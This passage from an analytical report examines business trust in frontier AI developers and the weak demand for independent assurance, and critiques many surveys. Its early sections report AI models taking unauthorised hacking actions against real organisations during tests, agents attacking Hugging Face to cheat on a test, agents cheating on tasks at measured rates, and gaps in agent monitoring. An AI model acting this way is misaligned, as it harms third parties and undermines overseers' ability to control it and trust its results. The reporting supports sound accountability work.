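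Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic took a more serious view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. When its researchers reran the most recent model from earlier points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

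By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, dating from January. Its first search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that had internet access. Staff discovered the missed runs while assembling records for an independent METR investigation that had not yet properly started. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain the incident. This made Anthropic's original emphasis on operational failure harder to defend. Anthropic had also sent Congress a letter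 blaming the misconfiguration, and later walked it back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled this better.

These incidents may not show how the products businesses buy would behave, because the models were carrying out hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These results are encouraging, but the developers produced them after the incidents and were assessing their own products.

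A company can also be harmed by a developer's tests without being its customer. Shortly after Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein advised businesses in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The European Commission reportedly plans to open formal investigations of both companies.

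### Monitoring and dismissals at OpenAI

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor AI agents inside the company. OpenAI had announced some changes before METR published. In August, it began requiring automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The most serious alerts now page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said it monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

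These changes address a weakness, because the monitors OpenAI had before July did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI believes its newer system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A second outside review could check whether the new system works as well as OpenAI expects.

On 9 October, about two weeks before METR published its findings on monitoring, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI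 maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish staff for mishandling secrets, but it can also use confidentiality rules against people who embarrass it. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who are unsure exactly what they are allowed to share may tell reviewers less.

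Outside reviewers depend heavily on conversations with a developer's staff, who know which records exist and which results worried people. Developers and reviewers can agree in advance on what employees may discuss. For example, Anthropic's agreement with METR for the investigation of Anthropic's four incidents permits Anthropic employees to share confidential information.

### How often do agents cheat?

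Reviews of different developers are hard to compare because their questions and levels of access differ. A common test avoids this problem. In early December the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in the same 25 scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were far higher for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

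The two Google models differ almost as much as the best and worst models on the list, so a customer learns little by asking only which developer is more trustworthy. A business could approve Google as a supplier based on one model and then deploy another that behaves very differently.

OpenAI comes out best only a few months after its agents attacked another company to cheat on a test. OpenAI said in August that it was expanding training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which may have helped. But the tracker measures a newer model in different conditions, and it covers only one kind of behaviour. A low cheating rate is good evidence about how a model's agents do their work, but much weaker evidence about whether the company secures its test systems or tells customers promptly when something goes wrong.

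The rates also depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios, so a customer should not expect the same percentages in its own work. The ranking is more useful than the exact figures. A business that plans to use coding agents, for example, could give each model some tasks with an obvious dishonest shortcut and count how often the model takes it.

### Should disclosed faults lower a customer's trust?

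When a developer discloses a fault, customers learn that something went wrong, which is a reason to trust the developer less. But they also learn that the developer looked for the fault, or at least did not hide it. Which matters more depends on what customers would have learned without the disclosure.

Anthropic's July disclosure was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack on its systems, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. The organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet about their cases. But Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and by then the earliest incident was about six months old.

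Some people suspect a commercial motive for such announcements. *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an article by the industry analyst Constellation Research, asks in its subtitle whether the news was a real worry or marketing. Announcing that a model can break into companies does advertise its abilities, but it also invites lawsuits and investigations. The affected organisations also suffered real harm, so marketing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

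Anthropic's August risk report describes another fault that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. Customers can give Anthropic credit for admitting this and still ask why it took eleven months to fix.

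In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this kind of openness mildly reassuring, provided that the company has not left out the worst. Customers cannot check whether it has, but an outside reviewer who sees the private version can. The result here was mixed, because the examples Anthropic withheld made its monitoring look worse to METR, but Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, which a company determined to protect its image would probably have prevented.

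First accounts deserve less trust than later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both published quickly, and both later had to describe their incidents as more serious than they first appeared. Early disclosure helps other companies that may be at risk, so customers should not want developers to wait until they are certain. But a business deciding whether to renew a contract would do better to wait for the full report and ask what outside reviewers were allowed to examine.

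Customers would also be wrong to punish every disclosure by moving to a supplier that has reported nothing. The new supplier may have better controls, or it may never have searched its records. Anthropic did not know about any of its four incidents until it looked. Before switching, a business can ask the new supplier whether it has done a similar search, how many test runs the search covered, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results.

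## What do surveys show about how far businesses trust AI and its developers?

Most business leaders in recent surveys trust AI with ordinary work, but very few would let it run an important process alone. Few surveys have asked whether they trust the frontier developers, so there is much less evidence about that. Headlines about "trust in AI" often don't separate trust in the technology from trust in its developers, so readers can mistake a finding about AI agents for proof that businesses distrust OpenAI or Anthropic.

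Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answer. The software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,250 IT decision-makers between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business*, 91% worried that AI could make a mistake that harms their organisation, but only about a quarter said it had already made mistakes that affected customers and profits. The 91% is a poor measure of distrust because almost anyone who runs a computer system would agree that it could make a damaging mistake. The smaller figure is more useful because it covers mistakes that had already happened.

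It also matters who answered. Surveying more people reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't make the sample representative. A poll of 5,000 people who chose to click on a link about AI may be less accurate than a random sample of 500. Dates matter more than in most fields, because people who answered in mid-2025 were judging models that developers have since replaced several times. It also helps to know who paid for the survey and what they sell.

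### Trust in AI's answers

The workplace research company Charter surveyed 5,002 workers who use AI. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees. A month earlier, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) had reported the same twofold gap and linked it to "cognitive offloading", or letting a machine do one's thinking.

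These figures are probably too high for the workforce as a whole. Charter left out people who don't use AI, some of whom presumably avoid it because they distrust it. Executives may also see fewer of AI's errors, since their staff often correct documents before passing them on.

SAS, which sells data analysis and AI software, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Three-quarters trusted generative AI, which produces text and images, but only 66% trusted AI agents. Nearly 90% said that agents play some part in decisions at their organisations. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) concluded that businesses are adopting AI faster than they are coming to trust it. The figures partly support this, because they imply that nearly a quarter of the respondents work with agents they do not trust. But an agent that sorts email into folders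 also plays a part in decisions, and a company can use one without trusting agents in general.

These surveys asked about AI and its output, so they are weak evidence about trust in the developers.

### Trust in agents that act alone

The most quoted figure on agents is that only 6% of business and technology leaders fully trusted them to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to handle core business processes*). Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 leaders worldwide in July 2025. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells software for automating business processes, sponsored the survey.

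Most of the others trusted agents within limits. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or to processes outside the core of the business. In total, 88% trusted agents with some kind of work, and 72% thought the benefits of agentic AI outweighed the risks. The survey is also 17 months old, so it is a poor guide to what leaders think of today's agents.

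VentureBeat regularly surveys companies with at least 100 employees. One series asks whether they let AI agents change live systems, such as the software behind a website, after automated tests but without a person's approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of the companies that deploy autonomous agents already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

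VentureBeat used the word "trusting" for these answers, but the respondents were describing practices and plans, which depend on the quality of a company's tests as well as its view of agents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which covers the June survey, reported that only one company in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

| Source and survey date | What respondents agreed to | Share |
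|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | Fully trusting automated evaluation | 5% |
| Lichtenberg, July 2025 | Fully trusting agents to run core processes alone | 6% |
| Plumb, August 2026 | Already letting some low-risk agents make changes without human review | 27% |
| Plumb, August 2026 | Already doing so or building towards it within a year (only companies with agents) | 56% |
| Semafor, published September 2026 | Trusting agentic AI | 66% |

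Most of this spread probably comes from how the questions are worded. About 5% of respondents express trust when a question includes the word "fully", compared with 66% when it asks about trust in general. A writer could therefore cite one figure to show that businesses trust agents, or another to show that they distrust them. The 27% figure is probably the most informative because it describes what companies already do.

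### Could chance explain VentureBeat's 19-point fall?

The fall from 75% to 56% in one month is large, but VentureBeat's samples are small. Its August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom deployed no autonomous agents. The 56% that gave the permissive answer were therefore about 66 of the remaining 118 or so companies.

The July numbers are less certain because the website Renascence gives the total sample, 108 companies, but not how many had agents. If 16% had no agents, as in August, about 91 companies answered the question and about 68 of them gave the permissive answer.

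Suppose that nothing really changed between the two months. The best estimate of the true share then comes from adding the groups together, which gives 134 out of 209, or 64%. Two random samples of these sizes would still differ a little by luck. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/91 + 1/118)) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

The 19-point fall is about 2.8 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, only about once in 200 tries. The 95% range for the true fall is roughly 6 to 32 points, so VentureBeat can be fairly sure there was a fall but not how large it was.

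The missing July number makes little difference. If all 108 companies had agents, chance is a slightly less plausible explanation for the fall. Under the usual test, a fall this large must have less than a one in 20 probability of happening by luck. It would fail that test only if fewer than about a third of the 108 companies had agents. If each month had only 40 companies, a 19-point fall would happen by luck about 7% of the time.

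However, this calculation assumes random samples, whereas VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. Plumb describes the result as a shift within the surveyed organisations, but showing that would require surveying the same organisations again.

VentureBeat did check one difference between the groups. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Among these buyers at companies that deploy agents, the permissive share fell further than it did overall, from 88% to 61%. They were more permissive than average in both months, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure. The check is useful, but the groups could differ in many other ways.

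Other answers suggest that the July and August respondents did differ. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Businesses rarely adopt software that fast, so it is more likely that August's respondents included more OpenAI customers. The share expecting human review to be the fastest-growing part of their reliability budget barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. A real move back to human approval would probably have affected those spending plans.

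July may also have been an unusually high point. About two-thirds of the companies in June's sample of 157 allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If that figure also leaves out companies without agents, the fall from June to August is only about 11 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about 8 times in 100.

VentureBeat also chose this result from many. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that VentureBeat ran five surveys in June alone, with 573 respondents in total, and warns that readers should treat some findings as showing only a direction. If an editor compares 20 unrelated answers from one month to the next and nothing has really changed, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one will move enough to look like a one-in-200 event.

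The August respondents were almost certainly more cautious than the July ones, but it is much less clear whether businesses in general became more cautious. If they did, the timing suggests it could be a reaction to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late July, though the survey doesn't establish a cause. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development was not the reason, because he published it later, on 12 September.

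Companies may have had bad experiences with their own tests. In August, 61% of those that test AI before release said that something had passed their tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

### Confidence in a company's own controls

Some surveys with "trust" in the title concern how companies manage AI themselves. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. It used their answers to rate each organisation's maturity in "responsible AI" on a four-level scale, covering matters such as risk management, data and the control of agents. The average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3.

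A company could reach the top of this scale while distrusting every AI supplier it uses. Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the top barrier to using agents more widely, which is the result most relevant to trust. That could reflect concerns about the models, the developers, outside attackers or the company's own staff, and McKinsey's summary does not separate them.

McKinsey also concludes that companies have become less confident in how they respond to AI incidents, but the evidence is thin. Only about 8% of organisations (roughly 40) reported an incident. Almost 60% of those (about 24) called their response "satisfactory" or worse, and many people would count "satisfactory" as a good answer.

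Many respondents were also judging work they were responsible for. Organisations where someone clearly owned responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 where nobody did. Clear ownership probably helps, but a person in charge of a programme also has a reason to rate it well.

Companies' public statements also suggest that many of their AI programmes are modest or that they say little about them. Just Capital, a non-profit that rates large companies, reviewed 1,002 of the biggest in the United States in August 2026. Its report, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, found that 498 had disclosed nothing on any of nine AI topics, and only 14% had published a policy that mentioned human oversight of AI. Some companies surely do more than they publish, but many business customers are no more open about their AI than the developers they depend on.

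In June, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers it surveyed were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The word "fully" matters to this result, because no customer fully controls a model that runs on a developer's machines. Gartner's 86% figure, on AI risk growing faster than AI value, is also relevant.

Moore (2026), in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, reports IBM research which found that British businesses were more enthusiastic about AI than ever but that many were split on where responsibility for it lies. That disagreement is a good reason to write clearer contracts, but it does not show that businesses distrust their suppliers. A business can trust its supplier and still expect it to pay for mistakes, or distrust the supplier and accept that its own managers must answer to customers.

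### How do sponsors affect the results?

Companies that sell security, monitoring or assurance pay for many surveys of trust in AI. Without falsifying anything, a sponsor can benefit by choosing questions likely to draw worried answers, putting the most alarming answer in the headline, and recommending the kind of product it sells.

Dynatrace, for example, sells observability tools, which record what software is doing so that engineers can find faults. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* presents a lack of trust as a main barrier to using agents widely, and better observability as a key requirement for overcoming it. The advice may be sound, since engineers need to see what agents are doing, but a company that sold staff training could have used the same worries to recommend training.

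Commercial interests are less obvious in the Harvard survey. Amazon Web Services sells tools for building agents, so a finding that only 6% of leaders fully trust agents seems to go against its interests. However, the report presents "enterprise orchestration", which means connecting a company's data and software through one governed layer, as a way to prepare for agents. Workato sells an automation platform, so a finding of low trust paired with this remedy suits its interests. In the survey, 74% of organisations were working on orchestration or planning it.

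Consultants have similar interests. McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had affected their operating profit by more than 5%. It calls such spending "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But a company that can spend $25 million on responsible AI is probably very large and spends much more on AI itself, which could explain the difference. EY (2026), which sells assurance, reports that senior leaders will accept higher costs and slower rollouts to depend less on a single supplier.

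VentureBeat, by contrast, publishes news and runs a conference on business AI, so it gains from a dramatic change in either direction.

These interests are a reason for caution about the size of any one figure, but they matter less when a survey compares two answers from the same people. The wording of SAS's questions might have made all trust look higher or lower, but that would not easily explain why its respondents trusted generative AI more than agents.

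### Do business leaders trust the frontier developers?

No known survey asks business leaders how much they trust the safety claims of named frontier developers, or whether they would accept self-regulation by those companies. Any claim about how many businesses distrust frontier developers therefore relies on journalism, surveys about other topics, or guesses based on what businesses buy.

Morning Consult's *Enterprise AI for SMBs* comes closest to measuring trust in individual developers, because it surveyed decision-makers at small and medium-sized businesses about eight named AI brands. It measured how readily each brand came to mind and how emotionally close buyers felt to it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among managers outside IT, Google scored 4.2 for closeness, OpenAI 3.9 and Anthropic 2.5. Among IT managers, OpenAI scored 4.3, Google 4.2 and Anthropic 2.5. Morning Consult gives no sample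 size or dates for the survey.

People rarely feel close to a brand they hardly know, so these scores partly reflect familiarity and are not a ranking of trust. Anthropic came to mind for 57% of the managers outside IT, compared with 87% for Google. Google's score is also probably due largely to its years of providing search and email. Nobody asked these buyers whether they believed the companies' safety claims.

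Morning Consult concludes that trust and security are among the main needs that lead small businesses to consider AI products. These concerns seem to stop fewer purchases than upfront commitments or pricing do. In the survey, 8.5% of buyers had not adopted a particular AI tool because the supplier could not pass a security review, while about 27% cited a large upfront commitment and about the same share cited complicated or unclear prices. The 8.5% may understate distrust, since many small businesses don't carry out security reviews.

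Alliance of CEOs' *Business Barometer Survey* (2026) asked chief executives early in the year which AI assistant would lead the market by the end of 2026. Claude got 33% and ChatGPT 32%. These predictions don't directly measure trust, since an executive can expect a company to win without trusting it. When asked how they choose an assistant, the executives put accuracy, which customers can test for themselves, first by a wide margin, with trust and security next.

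VentureBeat's August survey of agent platforms measured companies' use of named developers' tools rather than their trust in those developers. Marshall found that 52 of the 75 companies with OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 with Anthropic's. Distrust of Anthropic could explain the gap, but so could price, missing features or having installed OpenAI's tools first.

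Another VentureBeat article, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), does report distrust of suppliers. The median company in its survey ran three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies doubted suppliers' security and their controls on what an agent may access. Companies wanted to be able to impose their own rules. This distrust is fairly narrow, since a bank may doubt that a supplier's settings will keep an agent out of its payroll without doubting the supplier's honesty.

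Journalists have found broader distrust, though mostly among prominent people. Olson quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was sincere in proposing new regulation but noted that it "would be good for his business over the long-term". Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella favour open-weight models, but their companies profit when businesses run them on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's machines. Because these people have unusual interests, their views are weak evidence of what an ordinary insurer or manufacturer thinks.

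Olson also describes critics who distrust evaluators because the evaluators have financial and personal ties to developers. A survey that asked only whether leaders want outside checks could therefore mislead, because a leader might answer yes and still reject every evaluator now available.

Other evidence points towards more trust, notably large companies' growing comfort with direct hosting in the a16z survey.

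A better survey would not be hard to design. Pollsters could draw a random sample of companies and find the person who chooses AI suppliers at each one. They could ask whether that person expects each named developer to keep its promises about data, report a security breach promptly, and delay a model that fails its safety tests. They could then ask who should check that a developer does these things: the developer itself, an auditor it pays, an industry body or the government.

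### How do public polls compare?

Pollsters already ask the public about named people in AI. CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 81% put safety before innovation. The poll ended two days before President Trump announced an agreement under which the industry would police itself, with outside assessments of its models.

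Quinnipiac's 74% describes the public, so it is a poor substitute for the missing evidence on businesses. A business customer has used the product, may have a contract and know someone at the supplier, and often stands to gain or lose money on the next release. The respondents were also judging the leaders of AI companies as a group, so the figure doesn't show whether they distrust some developers more than others.

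Just Capital polled 1,000 American adults online on 18 August and found that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. Support was slightly higher, at 78%, among those who use AI every day. The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages are rough.

Daily users were also more supportive of self-regulation. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, 29% of daily users chose a coalition of AI technology leaders, compared with 18% of all respondents. An association of industry leaders overseen by Congress was chosen by 18% of daily users and 11% of all respondents. The most popular choice among all respondents seems to have been a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, with 23%. Just Capital attributes this result to daily users, which cannot be right if 29% of them chose the coalition.

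Business leaders who choose AI suppliers probably have more in common with daily AI users than with the average adult. If so, they may favour careful testing more than the public does and be more willing to let the industry organise it. They may also worry more about the downsides of delay. In the same poll, 46% of daily users thought that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, compared with 33% of all respondents.

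## Do businesses seek independent assurance, and why might their demand fall short?

Business leaders often say they want AI they can trust, but there is little sign that many insist on an outside check of the developer before buying. Economists distinguish stated demand, which is what buyers say they want, from revealed demand, which is what they pay for or require. A business gives up nothing by answering a survey, but if it insists on an audited supplier, it may have to pay more, wait longer or go without the best model.

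### Would business leaders trade speed for caution?

In December 2026, senior leaders told the accounting and consulting firm EY that they would accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier (*C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed*, 2026). Nine months earlier, however, EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reported that 85% of technology executives surveyed said their organisations prioritised speed to market and dealt with risks as they arose, while 15% said theirs prioritised exhaustive vetting before launch.

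EY asked different people about different things in March and December, so the results don't show that business leaders grew more cautious during 2026, whether because of the summer's break-ins or for another reason. The March figures come from 500 leaders in the American technology industry, all at organisations with at least 5,000 employees. The December survey is the sixth in a series that covers many industries. The fifth, which EY (2026) published in July, covered 534 American leaders in ten sectors, all senior vice-presidents or above. If EY chose a similar sample in December, technology companies made up only part of it. A software company that launches three months late may lose customers to a rival, whereas an insurer or a manufacturer can often wait that long for a better claims system without losing any.

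The wording of the March question also pushed executives towards choosing speed. The two shares add up to 100%, so EY seems to have offered only two options, and the cautious one called for "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". An executive whose company tests a product carefully for a month and then launches it would probably have chosen speed. In the same survey, half of the executives said their AI governance leaders could halt a high-priority project on their own authority if it failed the company's safety and ethical rules, and another 42% said those leaders could do so with approval from the board or chief executive. Companies that cared only about speed probably wouldn't have given anyone that power.

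Neither survey measured demand for independent oversight of developers. The March question was about companies vetting their own AI before launch. The December survey was about dependence on one supplier, which a business can reduce by signing a contract with another, even if no outsider has examined either.

Many companies may have more urgent problems of their own. In EY's March survey, 45% of executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year caused by employees using AI tools without permission, and no audit of OpenAI or Anthropic would have stopped those employees. A separate survey by EY and Oxford Economics covered 1,754 business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said AI agents could make or approve important business decisions at their organisations, but only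 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. A manager with money for one improvement could reasonably spend it on these internal controls rather than on independent assurance of AI developers.

### What do the accounting firms' surveys measure?

The most impressive figure on assurance comes from *What does it mean to “assure AI” in finance?* (2026) by KPMG, another large accounting firm. It reports that 94% of organisations already rely on third-party assurance providers, and calls this a shift "from optional validation to standard practice". At first sight, nearly every company seems to have outsiders check its AI.

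The 94% figure comes from a survey about AI in finance departments, and KPMG does not say what the assurance providers check. Companies with public shareholders must have their accounts audited, so a finance director thinking of the annual audit could truthfully have answered yes. KPMG also argues that auditors now need to look beyond financial statements to the data, models and controls behind them. This suggests that the 94% does not refer to outside checks of AI systems, since KPMG would hardly need to persuade companies to get such checks if nearly all of them already had. Even an auditor who examined a company's AI would normally look at how that company uses a model, and would have no right to inspect the developer that trained it.

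The accounting firm Grant Thornton reports in its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) that 78% of business leaders lacked strong confidence that their own organisations could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. The firm did not ask them whether they wanted an auditor to examine their suppliers, so the figure does not measure demand for such audits. In *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging*, the firm also explains that it used the word "audit" only "in a conceptual sense", so respondents were judging whether they could pass an audit with no fixed criteria.

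Leaders at companies further along with AI were much more confident of passing an audit. At companies that had fully integrated AI into their work, 74% were very confident, compared with 7% at companies still running pilots. Grant Thornton attributes the difference to good governance. That may be partly right, but leaders who have just completed a large project are also likely to feel good about it, and no one checked their answers against a real audit.

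A few weeks later, Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) reported much more confidence, with 74% of respondents believing their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. Schellman sells audits and certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Both results could be accurate, because someone who thinks their company would probably pass belongs to Schellman's 74% and also to the 78% in Grant Thornton's survey who lacked strong confidence. The samples also differed. Schellman surveyed people who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI as part of their jobs, and who were therefore in effect assessing their own work, whereas about three-quarters of Grant Thornton's respondents came from operations and finance.

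The survey found that 27% of respondents called their own governance programmes fully mature. In its headline, Schellman presents this as the share that "actually are" ready for an audit. But a company can pass an audit without a fully mature programme, and the 27% is also self-reported, so it doesn't show that the 74% are wrong.

Of these surveys, Schellman's has the most direct finding about suppliers. Only 36% of boards regularly discuss the risks of third-party AI, although companies increasingly use AI built into other companies' software. By comparison, 54% of organisations regularly report on AI governance to their boards or senior executives, so suppliers seem to get less attention at the top than the company's own use of AI. This is indirect evidence about demand for assurance, because a purchasing department can require an audit report without involving the board, and a board that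 regularly discusses suppliers may talk only about price.

| Survey and fieldwork | Respondents (all in the US) | Headline figure | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, January–February 2026 | 500 leaders at large technology companies | 85% put speed ahead of exhaustive vetting | The respondents' own companies |
| Grant Thornton, February–March 2026 | 950 senior leaders in ten industries | 78% lack strong confidence of passing an AI audit | The respondents' own companies |
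| Schellman, April–May 2026 | 525 people who work on AI at companies with at least 500 employees | 74% believe they could pass an AI audit | The respondents' own companies |
| Schellman, April–May 2026 | The same 525 people | 36% of boards regularly discuss third-party AI risk | Suppliers |

All four firms sell audits or advice on AI governance, so they gain if companies feel unready or if companies believe that everyone else already pays for assurance.

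### What do buyers ask for in practice?

Records of purchasing decisions would be much better evidence of demand than opinions. Examples include tenders that require an outside audit of the developer, contracts that a developer lost for lack of one, and the prices customers paid for one. The closest available figure for lost sales comes from Morning Consult's survey, in which 8.5% of smaller businesses had turned down an AI tool over a failed security review. But these reviews usually cover whether a product will protect data, and a developer could pass one without showing an outsider how it tests for dangerous abilities or monitors its agents.

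Many buyers do not ask for the documents that already exist. In May 2026 the British technology trade association techUK held a workshop on how organisations buy AI. According to techUK's account, carried by the public-sector news service Wired-Gov, buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff do not know how to interpret them. techUK also described suppliers' disclosures as largely inadequate and said buyers lacked the leverage or technical knowledge to demand more. Buyers do not need to request system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish them. Still, a purchasing team that cannot use a developer's free document is unlikely to pay an auditor for a more technical one.

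Customers who do buy assurance mostly want it before launch. Assurance companies told Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, that customers request monitoring of systems already in use less than any other service. This is a problem for anyone who depends on a frontier model, because faults can appear long after pre-launch checks, as Claude's did in 2025.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance industry. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or a little under £2 million each, so most of them are presumably small or do other work as well. Independent assurers make up a fairly small part of the industry. The roadmap suggests that the industry could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035, whereas research published for the government in 2024 put its potential at more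 than £6.53 billion by 2035. These estimates differ almost threefold, so neither is much use as a forecast of what customers will buy.

The strongest sign of weak revealed demand may be that businesses spent far more on AI without waiting for better assurance. Menlo estimated that their spending grew more than fivefold in the year to September 2026. As recently as January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, to be the highest level reached in current practice.

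Businesses that buy frontier models without a thorough independent audit may still value one. If none of the leading developers offers such an audit, a business that insists on one has to do without frontier models, and very few would go that far. If one developer published a much more thorough audit than its competitors, whether it then gained sales would be better evidence of what customers want.

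### Why does Partnership on AI think demand is low?

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, has studied demand for independent assurance in the most detail. Its March 2026 paper, *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, argues that demand falls well short of the value of assurance. Regulation, legal liability and market expectations can each lead a company to seek assurance, but the organisation considers all three too weak at present.

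*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) describes the report's five causes of weak demand. Many companies outside heavily regulated industries such as finance and health care do not know what can go wrong with AI or how much it could cost them. Some understand the risk but have never heard of independent assurers. Others are waiting for lawmakers. A bank, for example, has good reason to wait if it may have to pay for a second assessment when its regulator settles on different criteria. Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents, and many already have their own testing teams. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and has an interest in more assurance, and a colleague there took part in the workshop that informed the report.

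These causes affect two kinds of demand, which the discussion of AI assurance often treats as one. A company may want an assessor to examine its own system, such as a hospital's tool for sorting patients, or to examine a supplier. Ignorance of the risks could reduce both kinds of demand. But a developer's fear of exposing its secrets matters mainly when a customer wants the supplier examined, and the customer cannot overcome that fear by spending more. The hospital can let an assessor into its own offices, but it needs Anthropic's consent to send one into Anthropic's.

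People who work on assurance tend to share Partnership on AI's diagnosis. In March it ran a workshop in Glasgow with Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt attributes this largely to a lack of market incentives. When the organisers asked 76 people which remedies were most promising, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The difference is only about four people, so the order could easily have been reversed. Fewer chose promoting insurance or giving legal protection to companies with assured systems. Most attendees were assurance experts, researchers and policymakers, who are more likely than ordinary buyers to believe that businesses should want assurance.

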